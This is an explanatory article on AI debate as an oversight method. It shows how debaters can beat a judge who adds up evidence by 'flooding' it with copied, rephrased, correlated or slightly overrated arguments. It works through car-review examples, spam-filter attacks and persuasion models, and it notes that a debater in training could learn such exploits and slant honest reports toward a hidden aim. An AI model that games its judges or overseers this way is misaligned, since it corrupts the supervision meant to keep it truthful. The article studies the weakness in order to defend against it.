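# Flooding attacks on AI debate judges who add up evidence

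## What does a debate with independent evidence promise?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that a person cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. In some debate protocols, the judge treats each argument as a separate piece of evidence, gives it a weight, and adds up the weights on each side, much as people do with a list of pros and cons. This rule has attractive mathematical properties as long as the pieces of evidence are separate, but a debater who can pass off one piece of evidence as many can exploit it.

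Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their zero-sum game, both debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

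Their debates stay short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose Alice and Bob are asked for the best holiday destination, and Alice names Alaska while Bob names Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. They don't go on to compare beaches, temperatures and air fares. The full reason for the answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the one path that two strong opponents pick through it serves as evidence about the rest.

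But many judgments depend on several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. Whether a used car is reliable, for example, may depend on a dozen indications. Irving and his co-authors suggested that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until the dispute narrows to a single consideration. They thought this would work perfectly where considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but were unsure about other cases. For arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, they also proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They wanted experiments before anyone relied on this, since people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

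Theorists have since worked mainly on debates that break a claim into subclaims. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can produce an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot efficiently locate. Researchers have proposed a series of protocols to get around this problem, most recently Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The most direct treatment of adding up evidence is an older paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* by Kovařík and Carey (2019), which requires a little probability theory first.

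### Why independent evidence adds

Let H be the claim "this car is reliable". The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if H is true than if H is false. If 60 of every 100 reliable cars get a favourable review from their owner, and 40 of every 100 unreliable ones do, a favourable review has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

The odds for a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule takes a simple form in odds:

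odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

With two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the judge needs the likelihood ratio of the pair. The rules of probability split it into two factors:

P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not H and E₁)

The first factor is the ordinary likelihood ratio of E₁. The second measures what E₂ adds for someone who already knows E₁, and in general nobody can calculate it from E₂ alone.

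Conditional independence removes the complication. Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. They may still be correlated overall. For example, cars with good reviews tend to pass inspections, because reliable cars do well on both. Conditional independence requires only that, among reliable cars, those with good reviews pass just as often as the others, and likewise among unreliable ones. E₁ then drops out of the second factor, which becomes the ordinary likelihood ratio of E₂. The same step works for any number of pieces of evidence, so their likelihood ratios multiply.

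Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds goes by the name of log-odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Each argument, taken alone, shifts the log-odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and the size of that shift is its evidence strength. Hence the additive rule:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + total strength of the arguments for − total strength of the arguments against

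An additive judge is a judge who applies this rule to every set of arguments, as if they were all conditionally independent.

In the car example, with invented numbers, the judge starts from even odds. One owner's review favours "reliable" by 1.5 to 1, and a mechanic's inspection counts against it by 20 to 1.

| | Likelihood ratio for "reliable" | Shift in log-odds | Odds afterwards | Probability |
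|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Owner's review | 1.5 | +0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Mechanic's inspection | 1/20 | −3.00 | 0.075 to 1 | 7.0% |

If the judge hears the inspection first, the belief drops to 4.8% and then rises to the same 7.0%. The third column uses natural logarithms, and another base would rescale it without changing the probabilities. On this scale, the inspection weighs a little more than seven such reviews.

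### A debate about features

Kovařík and Carey, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the simplest model for studying when debate leads to the truth. In their model, called feature debate, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters see the whole list, while the judge knows only how probable each combination of values is. The question they debate is the value of some quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the features.

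Both debaters name an answer at the same time, and one is chosen at random to speak first. They then take turns making arguments, each of which reveals one feature, such as "the value of feature 17 is 0.3". The judge hears at most 2N arguments, N from each side, then forms a belief by updating correctly on the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins by the difference between the two answers' distances from it.

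The idea comes from an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed its pixels one at a time to an image classifier. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six that the debaters chose. The debaters could not dispute a pixel or use one to answer another. Feature debate has the same limitation, since debaters cannot rebut anything or make a general claim and defend it under questioning. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this gap in their model and regard such high-level claims as critical to the success of debate in practice.

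For debates about independent evidence, they add a hidden yes-or-no fact, X, which the debaters cannot reveal, and assume that all the features are conditionally independent given X. In the example, X is whether the car is reliable, and the features are the review, the inspection and any other evidence about its reliability. They consider independence a reasonable approximation for weighing pros and cons, as in their own example of choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaires filled in by people who have no contact with each other.

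In this model, the correct answer to "How likely is X?" is the probability that someone would reach after seeing every feature. A debate can therefore be perfectly accurate in giving a car a 7% chance of lasting, even if the car then runs for twenty years.

### How the best debaters play

Under the additive rule, every feature either raises the probability of X, lowers it, or is irrelevant and has a strength of zero. Once the debaters have given different answers, one wants the judge's belief in X to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. Each therefore presents the N strongest arguments for its side. A debater who runs out of helpful features presents irrelevant ones, which don't hurt its case.

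When evidence is independent, the order in which the debaters speak makes no difference. In feature debates generally, the debater who speaks last has an edge because the opponent cannot respond. Kovařík and Carey work out the judge's final belief if the debater arguing for a high value speaks first, and if that debater speaks second. Every answer between those two beliefs is optimal, and if the debaters pick different answers from that range, whoever speaks second gains the whole distance between them. In one of their examples the range runs from 0 to 1, and each new argument moves the judge from near-certainty one way to near-certainty the other.

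With independent evidence, an argument shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever came before it. No reply can do better than the next strongest argument available, so debaters gain nothing by waiting. The paper's Corollary 12 shows that the range of optimal answers then narrows to one, if the evidence strengths are bounded. That answer is the probability whose log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the total strength of the N strongest arguments for, minus the total strength of the N strongest arguments against. Both debaters do best to give it from the start.

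The car example shows this if we add a complete service history that favours "reliable" by 3 to 1, independently of the other evidence. Each debater gets one argument. The debater arguing for the car presents the service history and leaves out the review, while the other presents the inspection. The judge ends at odds of 3 to 20, or a 13.0% probability that the car is reliable, which is also the answer both debaters should have given. Someone who had also read the review would say 18.4%.

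### Which guarantees hold, and when

The gap between 13.0% and 18.4% closes with a longer debate. Kovařík and Carey prove (Proposition 9) that a feature debate leads to the true answer whenever the question depends on no more than N features, even if the evidence is not independent. Either debater could alone reveal everything relevant within N turns, so neither can gain from an answer that full information would contradict.

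This guarantee is also as strong as a general one can be, because with N + 1 relevant features the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if N + 1 conditions all hold, and each is almost certain in advance to fail. If they do all hold, the honest debater can show only N of them. The opponent can avoid revealing the last one by talking about something else, and the judge will still wrongly believe the claim is false. Or suppose the question is whether the number of features with value 1 is odd or even, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge then has no reason to move from 50% until the last relevant feature is revealed.

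When the evidence is independent, too small an N causes a less severe failure. Each side has arguments left over, and Kovařík and Carey show that the error, in log-odds, is the difference between the total strengths of the two sides' unused arguments. This result again requires the evidence strengths to be bounded, and at most one side's unused arguments may have infinite total strength. In the car example, the unused review accounts for the whole error of 0.41 in log-odds. An error of 0.1 in log-odds changes the probability by about 2.5 percentage points when the belief is near 50%, and by much less when it is near 0% or 100%.

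Only the difference between the two unused piles of evidence counts, so two large piles can cancel. If they don't, the additive judge goes badly wrong, even when both debaters are honest and the evidence is uncorrelated. Suppose there are a hundred independent reviews of the car, each with a strength of 1.5 to 1, and that 40 are favourable and 60 unfavourable. Anyone who read them all would put the odds against the car at 1.5²⁰ to 1, or about 3,300 to 1. With N = 10, each debater shows ten reviews, the reviews cancel, and the judge stays at 50%. The judge's belief moves only once N passes 40 and the favourable reviews run out, and it is correct at N = 60. A small N can therefore cause errors of its own, which anyone considering limits on N as a defence has to take into account.

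The error also doesn't always shrink steadily as the debate goes on. Suppose one side has two arguments of strength 1, and the other has one of strength 1 and two of strength 0.5. After one argument each, both sides' unused arguments have the same total strength, so the error is zero. It rises to 0.5 after the second round and returns to zero after the third.

If the debaters present their arguments from strongest to weakest, the judge can also stop early. None of a debater's later arguments can be stronger than their latest one, so the judge can calculate the most that the remaining turns could contribute. Once the debater who is behind can no longer move the judge's belief across the midpoint between the two answers, the winner is certain and the judge can stop.

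Suppose each side has five arguments about the car, and the debaters' answers are 90% and 10%. The debater arguing for the car has presented the service history and then the review, while the opponent has presented the inspection and something irrelevant. The belief is now 18.4%. Three more arguments of at most 1.5 to 1 could multiply the odds by 3.4 and raise the belief to 43%, which is short of the 50% midpoint, so the judge can stop. The judge could not have stopped one round earlier, because the only argument for the car so far had a strength of 3 to 1, and four more of that strength would have raised the belief far past the midpoint. Early stopping saves effort only when at least one debater has given a suboptimal answer, as is likely during training, because two perfect debaters would agree from the start.

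The same reasoning limits the judge's final error. If the question depends on at most K features and the debate has revealed 2N of them, at most K − 2N remain unseen, and none of these can be stronger than the stronger of the two sides' final arguments. The judge's final log-odds therefore differ from the correct log-odds by at most K − 2N times that argument's strength.

This is more useful the weaker the arguments have become by the end. For example, a debate might have ten relevant features, three arguments from each side, and a final belief of 18.4%. If the stronger of the two final arguments was worth 1.5 to 1, the correct answer could lie between about 4% and 53%. If it was worth 1.1 to 1, the range narrows to 13% to 25%.

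### What the guarantees take for granted

All of this depends on conditional independence, and on several other assumptions that a real debate may not meet.

Debaters make only truthful statements. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because the opponent can point to a lie, and the judge can then check the feature in question and punish the liar. The judge can check one feature per debate, which is enough under these rules. This argument is convincing for pixels, but checking that somebody wrote a review doesn't show what the review is worth. Truthfulness also doesn't determine what a judge concludes from a debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) stress in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that honest debaters still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They study another protocol, in which one debater cross-examines the other, and find that a debater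 can slant its reports slightly towards a hidden aim without hurting its chances of winning.

In the model, the judge knows the strength of every piece of evidence because it knows how probable each combination of features is. A real judge has to estimate these strengths, and the estimates depend partly on how the arguments are presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of arbitrary rhetoric may well be lower. Adding up the evidence does not reduce such errors when they all favor the same side. If a judge overstates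 the odds by a factor of 1.2 for each of ten arguments on one side, the final odds are wrong by a factor of 6.2.

The judge also ignores that debaters choose their evidence. Kovařík and Carey say so in a footnote, where they compare the assumption to "naive Bayes", a classification method that treats all its inputs as conditionally independent. In the example of the hundred reviews, with N = 10, the judge might know how many reviews exist. The debater arguing for the car presents five favourable reviews and then describes the paintwork, while the opponent presents ten unfavourable reviews. The additive judge gives the car an 11.6% probability of being reliable. A judge who asked why the favourable reviews stopped at five would conclude that the other ninety-five were unfavourable, and would be almost certain that the car is unreliable. Early stopping and the error bound both rely on this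 kind of inference, from what a debater has shown to what that debater must have left, so it is a little odd that the judge's belief doesn't use it.

Finally, no debater may reveal a feature twice. In the model, the protocol enforces this rule by removing each feature's number from the list once a debater has used it. For arguments in ordinary language, which have no numbers, Kovařík and Carey note that a designer can automatically block the repetition of a particular string of text but must rely on the judge to notice when a debater has rephrased an old point.

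## How does a flood of arguments beat a judge who adds?

A long list of weak arguments can make a strong case, and an additive judge is right to accept it if the arguments are independent and the judge has rated each one correctly. In the car example, the mechanic's inspection counts 20 to 1 against the car and a favourable review counts 1.5 to 1 for it, which leaves a 7.0% probability that the car is reliable. Suppose instead that twelve owners who have never met each write a favourable review. Together, the reviews favour "reliable" by 1.5¹² to 1, or about 130 to 1, which outweighs the inspection and raises the probability to 86.6%. A judge who ignored weak arguments on principle would miss most of what the owners know.

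Flooding means winning by the number of arguments when together they carry less evidence than the judge gets by adding them up. The simplest way is to present the same piece of evidence many times. The numbers in the examples below are invented, like those in the car example.

### Copies

Suppose twelve websites produced the twelve reviews by rewording the same press release, which is as strong evidence as one owner's review. A judge who has read one of the twelve and knows where it came from can predict that the next will be favourable, whether or not the car is reliable. For this judge, the second review and the ten after it each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the correct probability stays at 7.0%.

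The additive judge multiplies the odds by 1.5 twelve times and reaches 86.6%, the same as with the twelve owners. This judge's belief is 46.1% after seven reviews and 56.2% after the eighth, so a review that contains nothing new changes the verdict.

Each of these reviews after the first is a near-duplicate, an argument that restates an earlier one or rests on the same source. All twelve reviews exist, and the debater hasn't lied about any of them. Any one of them alone would deserve the weight the judge gives it, so the judge's only mistake is adding those weights together.

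### Partly overlapping arguments

Arguments can also share only part of their evidence. Suppose twelve reviewers have read the same magazine's road test, which is favourable for 60% of reliable cars and 40% of unreliable ones. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of repeating the magazine's verdict, and otherwise reports their own experience, which is favourable at the same rates. One favourable review is still worth exactly 1.5 to 1, but twelve are worth only about 7.4 to 1, because the magazine may account for much of their agreement. Five independent favourable reviews would be worth about the same, so the effective number of arguments is about five.

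The table shows the probability that the car is reliable, given the inspection and a number of favourable reviews. The additive judge always arrives at the figures in the second column.

| Favourable reviews | If independent | If partly overlapping | If copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 20.2% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 17.9% | 7.0% |
| 12 | 86.6% | 27.1% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 52.0% | 7.0% |

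Enough partly overlapping reviews do eventually make a good case. A judge who understood how the reviewers work would side with the car at the twentieth review, but the additive judge does so at the eighth. A judge who noticed the overlap and threw out all reviews but one would give them too little weight, and would still put the probability at 7.0% after twenty.

In other cases, the total worth of the evidence has a ceiling. Suppose the reviewers have no experience of their own and only report the magazine's verdict, which each of them gets wrong 10% of the time. A favourable review is then worth 1.38 to 1, and the additive judge values twelve of them at 48 to 1. But however many people report the verdict, their reviews together cannot be worth more than the road test itself, which is worth 1.5 to 1.

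### Irrelevant points that the judge slightly overrates

Even independent arguments can mislead a judge who rates them wrongly. Suppose a debater makes 100 points that have no bearing on the car's reliability, such as the colour of the seats or the punctuality of the seller. Each should have a likelihood ratio of 1, but the judge rates each at 1.05 to 1. One such point moves a belief from 50% to 51.2%, a change few people would notice in themselves. All 100 together come to about 131 to 1, slightly more than the twelve reviews, and 62 are enough to outweigh the inspection. If a more careful judge rates each point at 1.01 to 1, outweighing the inspection takes 302 points.

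These errors do harm only if they add up in one side's favor. If the opponent also makes 100 irrelevant points and the judge overrates them equally, the two floods cancel. If the judge's errors are random, some too high and some too low, they largely cancel even within one side's arguments. A hundred random errors of this size typically change the odds by a factor of about 1.6. But a debater who can predict the errors can make only the points that the judge overrates, so that the errors all favor the debater's side again.

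Spammers have done this to email filters. A naive Bayes filter is an additive judge. It gives each word of a message a weight in log-odds and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. They trained a filter on about half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

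Whether the attack worked, and how many words it took, depended on how the spammer chose them. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed at least about 900. About 112 were enough if they were common in news articles and rare in spam. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30. Even the most helpful word supplied only 13% of the weight needed to get a message past the filter.

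Lowd and Meek ran the same attacks on a maximum entropy filter, which learns all its weights together and so doesn't assume that words are independent. It missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter at the same rate of false alarms, but adding 30 well-chosen words still got half of the blocked spam through. The filter had learned its weights from ordinary email, where people write "meeting" because they have a meeting. In the attack, the added words all have the same cause, the spammer's wish to get past the filter, so they aren't evidence of whether the message is legitimate. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites later work in which adding even one word still significantly reduced the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter.

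An AI debater in training is much like the spammer with test messages. It takes part in many debates, and after each one it gets a reward that depends on the judge's decision. It can learn which kinds of filler win without understanding why the judge makes mistakes.

### Why selecting evidence is a lesser problem

Debaters also mislead by leaving things out, but in a debate this is easier to correct, because when one side withholds independent evidence, the other is motivated and able to present it. Suppose that, besides the twelve independent owners, eight others wrote unfavourable reviews, each of which counts 1.5 to 1 against the car. The debater arguing for the car omits these eight reviews. The opponent presents them along with the inspection, and the judge ends at 20.2%, which is correct given all the evidence.

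Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the decision-maker can verify what they present. They found that competition is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, but that it can help such a decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a zero-sum debate, the two debaters' interests are completely opposed.

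This doesn't help against the twelve copies. The opponent could tell the judge that all twelve writers used the same press release, but that fact is not evidence about whether the car is reliable. Its strength is therefore zero, and an additive judge who hears it leaves the total unchanged. The opponent would need a move that changes the weight of arguments already presented, and feature debate has no such move.

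Copies also spoil the count of each side's arguments, which would otherwise be useful to a judge. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have gone along with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other. Two economists with opposing views know all 40, and each presents four that favour their own view. Since either side can easily find four, the politician learns nothing from them. An additive judge who gave the eight examples equal weight would also end with the same belief they started with.

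Heckett and Conitzer propose testing how many examples each economist can choose from. The politician might announce a preference for countries whose names have seven letters. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. If neither economist knows which examples the other has, the politician can rank all possible examples at random in advance and favour whoever presents the higher-ranked one. If each economist presents one example, the economist with 32 to choose from would win 80% of the time.

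This assumes that the facts limit what each economist can present. Suppose the economist with 8 examples could describe each of them in five ways, and the ranking counted each description as a separate example. This economist would then have 40 entries against 32 and would win 56% of the time. The number of arguments is informative only if each new argument requires a new fact.

### Which judges are vulnerable

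This is consistent with Kovařík and Carey's results. The judge in feature debate knows how probable every combination of features is, so it knows that the twelve reviews always agree. After the first review, the other eleven give this judge no new evidence, and a debater who presents them wastes those turns. Flooding works against a judge who adds up the strengths even when the features are not conditionally independent.

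This mistake is known as correlation neglect. The economics paper *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models its effects in a social network where people talk repeatedly and fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. A view that reaches a listener by several routes counts several times, so a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are. In a debate, skill at rewording could increase a debater's influence in the same way that good connections do in the network.

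The rules of feature debate stop a debater from using the same feature twice, but they allow two different features that rest on the same source, such as two reviews based on one press release. Only the model's assumption that features are independent excludes such a pair. When debaters argue in ordinary language, even the rule against repeating a feature depends on the judge noticing rephrasings.

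Experiments with AI debaters have handled repetition differently. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the instructions warn debaters that they will lose points for repeating arguments or for citing the same verified evidence in every round, but the judge has to notice when they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions for debates with a single judge set three rounds and a word limit and forbid closing summaries, but they do not forbid restating a point in other words. Both sets of instructions tell debaters that their primary objective is to win.

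Both rules could miss the twelve reviews. The reviews have different authors and wording, and their text may not show that they share a source.

### The best strategy when rephrasing is free

The 86.6% in the example depends on the opponent presenting the inspection only once. If the judge never notices rephrased arguments, the opponent can also repeat the inspection, for example as a report on the gearbox, a warning about repair costs, or the opinion of an experienced mechanic. Twelve versions of the inspection would easily outweigh twelve copies of a review.

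Against an additive judge, the best move is always the strongest argument available. In feature debate, each argument is available only once. With free rephrasing, it stays available, so each debater makes the same argument N times:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + N × (strength of the strongest argument for − strength of the strongest argument against)

The judge then ignores all the other evidence, so a side with one strong argument beats a side with many slightly weaker ones, whatever the total. Suppose a second car has just passed a roadworthiness test, which favours "reliable" by 4 to 1, but shows five independent signs of neglect, each favouring "unreliable" by 3 to 1. If the odds start even, the full evidence gives a 1.6% probability that this car is reliable.

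| Arguments per side | Judge's belief without repetition | Judge's belief with free rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 94.7% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 99.7% |

Without repetition, the judge corrects its early mistake as the debaters present their weaker arguments, and it is exactly right from the fifth round on. With free rephrasing, the judge moves steadily towards certainty in the wrong answer, although it hears nothing after the first round that could justify the growing confidence. In an earlier version of their paper on persuasion bias, Zwiebel, Vayanos and DeMarzo describe this cumulative effect of repeated exposure as pervasive in how people form opinions.

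Even when the right side wins, the judge's probability is wrong. For the first car, the strongest arguments are the service history, at 3 to 1 in favour, and the inspection, at 20 to 1 against. The judge reaches 13.0% after hearing one argument from each side, 2.2% after two from each, and less than 0.01% after five from each. The shortest debate comes closest to 18.4%, the probability that someone who knew all the evidence would give.

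A debater who uses a turn for a new but weaker argument also adds less to the judge's total than one who restates a stronger argument, so training that rewards winning will discourage weaker new arguments in honest and dishonest debaters alike. The judge would have to recognise restatements fairly often to change this incentive. Suppose the debater arguing for the first car has presented the service history and has one turn left, and the judge gives no weight to restatements they recognise but doesn't otherwise punish them. On average, restating the service history moves the log-odds further than presenting the review does, unless the judge recognises at least 63% of restatements.

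### What happens to the guarantees

Kovařík and Carey suggest a way to model a biased judge that fits this case well. Such a judge starts with wrong probabilities for the possible worlds but updates correctly from there. An additive judge who faces copies reasons as if the reviews were independent, which would be correct if they were. The guarantees about how debaters play still hold, because they depend only on what the judge will believe, but the guarantees about accuracy fail because they require the judge's starting probabilities to be right.

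Each argument still has a fixed weight, so the order of speaking still makes no difference, and there is still one optimal answer that both debaters do best to give from the start. That answer is now the one the flooded judge will reach. In a debate about the second car with 20 arguments per side, both debaters should say 99.7%. An observer would see two strong opponents who agree with each other and with the judge, and would have no dispute to investigate.

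This also disables a warning sign that Kovařík and Carey propose. They show that if reversing the speaking order in a feature debate would change the judge's final belief, the error is at least half of that change. They therefore recommend treating a large effect of speaking order as a sign that the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A flooded debate passes this test because reversing the order doesn't change the judge's final belief.

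Early stopping works as before, but it only predicts the verdict, which may be the wrong one.

The guarantee for sufficiently long debates fails when the judge adds up evidence. Either debater can still reveal every relevant feature, and a judge who understands how the features are related will then know the true answer, even if they are correlated, but the additive judge will not. The twelve copied reviews and the inspection are everything relevant to the car, yet after hearing them all, the additive judge's belief is still 86.6% instead of 7.0%. An honest debater who insists on full disclosure leaves this judge further from the truth than if the judge had heard only one of the twelve reviews.

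The formula that derives the judge's error from the two sides' unused arguments fails in the same example. Neither side has any arguments left, so the formula predicts an error of zero, but the actual error is 4.46 in log-odds, from eleven superfluous reviews at about 0.41 each. If debaters can rephrase freely, the formula doesn't apply, because it allows at most one side to have unlimited evidence in total. An additive judge counts every restatement as new evidence, so to the judge both debaters have an unlimited supply.

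Kovařík and Carey's upper limit on the judge's error shrinks as the final arguments get weaker, which makes it particularly misleading in a flood of weak points. Suppose a debate ends with arguments that the judge rates at 1.05 to 1, and ten features remain unseen. The limit then implies that the judge's odds are wrong by a factor of 1.6 at most. But if the judge has already accepted 100 irrelevant points at 1.05 to 1, those points alone make the odds wrong by a factor of about 131. The debate looks nearly settled because the final arguments are weak, but they are weak only because one debater has nothing left but filler.

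### Flooding and distraction

Kovařík and Carey describe another way to flood a debate, which they call distracting evidence. It wastes the opponent's turns, and it works even on a judge who knows exactly how the features are related.

In their construction, a question comes with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Neither affects the judge's belief until a debater mentions it. When a dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief collapses because a fix is so improbable, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the fix. For example, the dishonest debater might say that the manufacturer has recalled this model because of its gearbox, and the honest one might reply that the seller has had the gearbox replaced. The judge's belief returns to where it was, but the honest debater has one turn fewer for everything else.

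The dishonest debater can repeat this with other problems, or look for a problem that takes several facts to clear up. Suppose the honest debater needs six turns to make the case for the car, and the opponent raises ten problems that each take three turns to answer. The honest debater now needs 36 turns. If the debate ends sooner, the judge is left with a false first impression.

A longer debate defeats distraction because the honest debater, who has a good answer to each point, eventually has time to give them all, and the judge then believes the truth. It doesn't defeat flooding, because the attacker uses the extra turns to add more copies. The honest debater may already have plenty of time to respond to a flood but have no answer that an additive judge would count.

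Distraction works only on a judge who sees how arguments affect one another. The replacement gearbox reassures the judge only because of the recall, and a buyer who had never heard of the recall would learn almost nothing from the replacement. An additive judge gives the replacement that same small weight, even after hearing about the recall. So if the recall counts 20 to 1 against the car, it still does after the honest debater has fully answered it.

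## Can correlation be hidden from a judge who checks each argument separately?

To guard against floods of weak arguments, a judge might check each argument before adding it. The judge could use earlier cases with known answers to count how often that kind of argument came up when the claim was true and when it was false, then give it only the weight those rates support. This check catches irrelevant points that the judge has overrated, but it can't catch correlation, which is a relationship between arguments. A careful reader may still notice that twelve reviews paraphrase one press release, but arguments that are more weakly correlated don't resemble each other in this way.

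### Many weakly correlated arguments

The effect is easiest to calculate for measurements with bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors. Suppose n mechanics each give a car a score. Reliable cars score a on average and unreliable ones −a, and the scores vary around those averages with variance v. A single score x then shifts the log-odds by 2ax/v, so a judge who adds up all n scores gets

additive shift = 2a × n × average score / v

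This is correct if the mechanics' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the errors of any two mechanics have a correlation of r, perhaps because they all learned from the same manual. The variance of the sum of the scores then consists of n variances of size v and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Since the mechanics are equally good and equally correlated, their average contains everything the scores reveal about the car. It works like one measurement with this variance, so the correct shift is 2a × average score / variance of the average. That is the additive shift divided by 1 + (n − 1)r. The additive judge therefore overstates the shift by exactly this factor, and the whole set is worth

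effective number of arguments = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With fifty mechanics and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the fifty scores are worth about 8.5 independent ones. If the scores, correctly combined, favour "reliable" by 2.7 to 1, a judge who started from even odds should give it a probability of 73%, but the additive judge gets 365 to 1, or 99.7%. More mechanics hardly help, because the effective number of independent scores can never exceed 1/r, or ten here.

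| Arguments | Effective number if r = 0.01 | Overstated by a factor of | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 100.9 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the Gaussian case in detail and found that when sources are positively dependent, the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. The formula describes averages. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the same effective number and warns that it does not determine the outcome of a majority vote.

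A correlation of 0.1 between two mechanics' errors is hard to detect, because one mechanic's errors account for only 1% of the variation in the other's. A judge who compared the two on cars of known reliability would need about 780 cars for an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test. If all fifty mechanics scored the same cars, about four cars would be enough, because the variance of their average would be 5.9 times what the judge expected. But a debate usually supplies only one set of arguments about one question. If fifty mechanics all overrate a single car, their scores look just like fifty independent scores of a better car.

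Dependence can also make an additive judge undercount. With a correlation of −0.01, errors tend to cancel, and fifty scores are worth about 98 independent ones. The judge can also miss what two facts show mainly in combination. For example, a used car's odometer shows 30,000 kilometres, but an old invoice records 90,000. Low mileage is a good sign and the invoice alone is unremarkable, but together they show that somebody has wound the odometer back. An additive judge who hears both still counts the low mileage in the car's favour.

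### A sender who controls the correlations

The mechanics did not plan their errors, but *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) asks what someone who could plan the correlations would achieve. In its model, drawn from the economics of persuasion, a sender decides in advance how evidence will arise, much as a company might design a series of trials of its own product. The sender cannot alter or withhold the results afterwards. A receiver sees the results, which economists call signals, and forms a belief about a claim. She knows how probable each signal, taken alone, is if the claim is true and if it is false. Her only mistake is to treat the signals as conditionally independent, so she is an additive judge who has checked every argument separately.

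Levy and colleagues prove that this mistake gives the sender full control over the receiver's beliefs in the long run. The sender can choose any belief for her to hold if the claim is true, and any belief for her to hold if it is false. In either case, the probability that she ends up as close as the sender likes to the chosen belief approaches 1 as the number of signals grows. The theorem also covers questions with more than two possible answers.

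An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. A claim has a prior probability of 1/3. The sender has 10,000 signals, each of which is favourable with probability 0.52 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. The sender links them like this:

- If the claim is true, exactly 5,200 signals are favourable, and chance decides which.
- If the claim is false, exactly 5,200 are favourable with probability 0.9615, again at random, and otherwise none are.

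Every signal passes when the judge checks it separately. If the claim is true, each signal has a 52% chance of being favourable. If it is false, the chance is 0.9615 × 0.52, or 50%.

Now the judge sees 5,200 favourable signals. Each favourable signal multiplies the odds by 1.04 and each unfavourable one by 0.96. The favourable signals add 203.95 to the log-odds and the others subtract 195.95. The net shift of 8.00 multiplies the odds by about 3,000. From prior odds of 1 to 2, the additive judge reaches roughly 1,500 to 1 and believes the claim at over 99.9%. This would be right if the signals were independent, because the number of favourable signals would then rarely differ from 5,000 by more than 100 when the claim is false, and 5,200 would be extremely unlikely.

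But the sender has arranged for this result to occur every time the claim is true and 96.15% of the time when it is false. All 10,000 signals together therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9615, or 1.04, the same as one favourable signal alone, and the correct belief is 34.2%.

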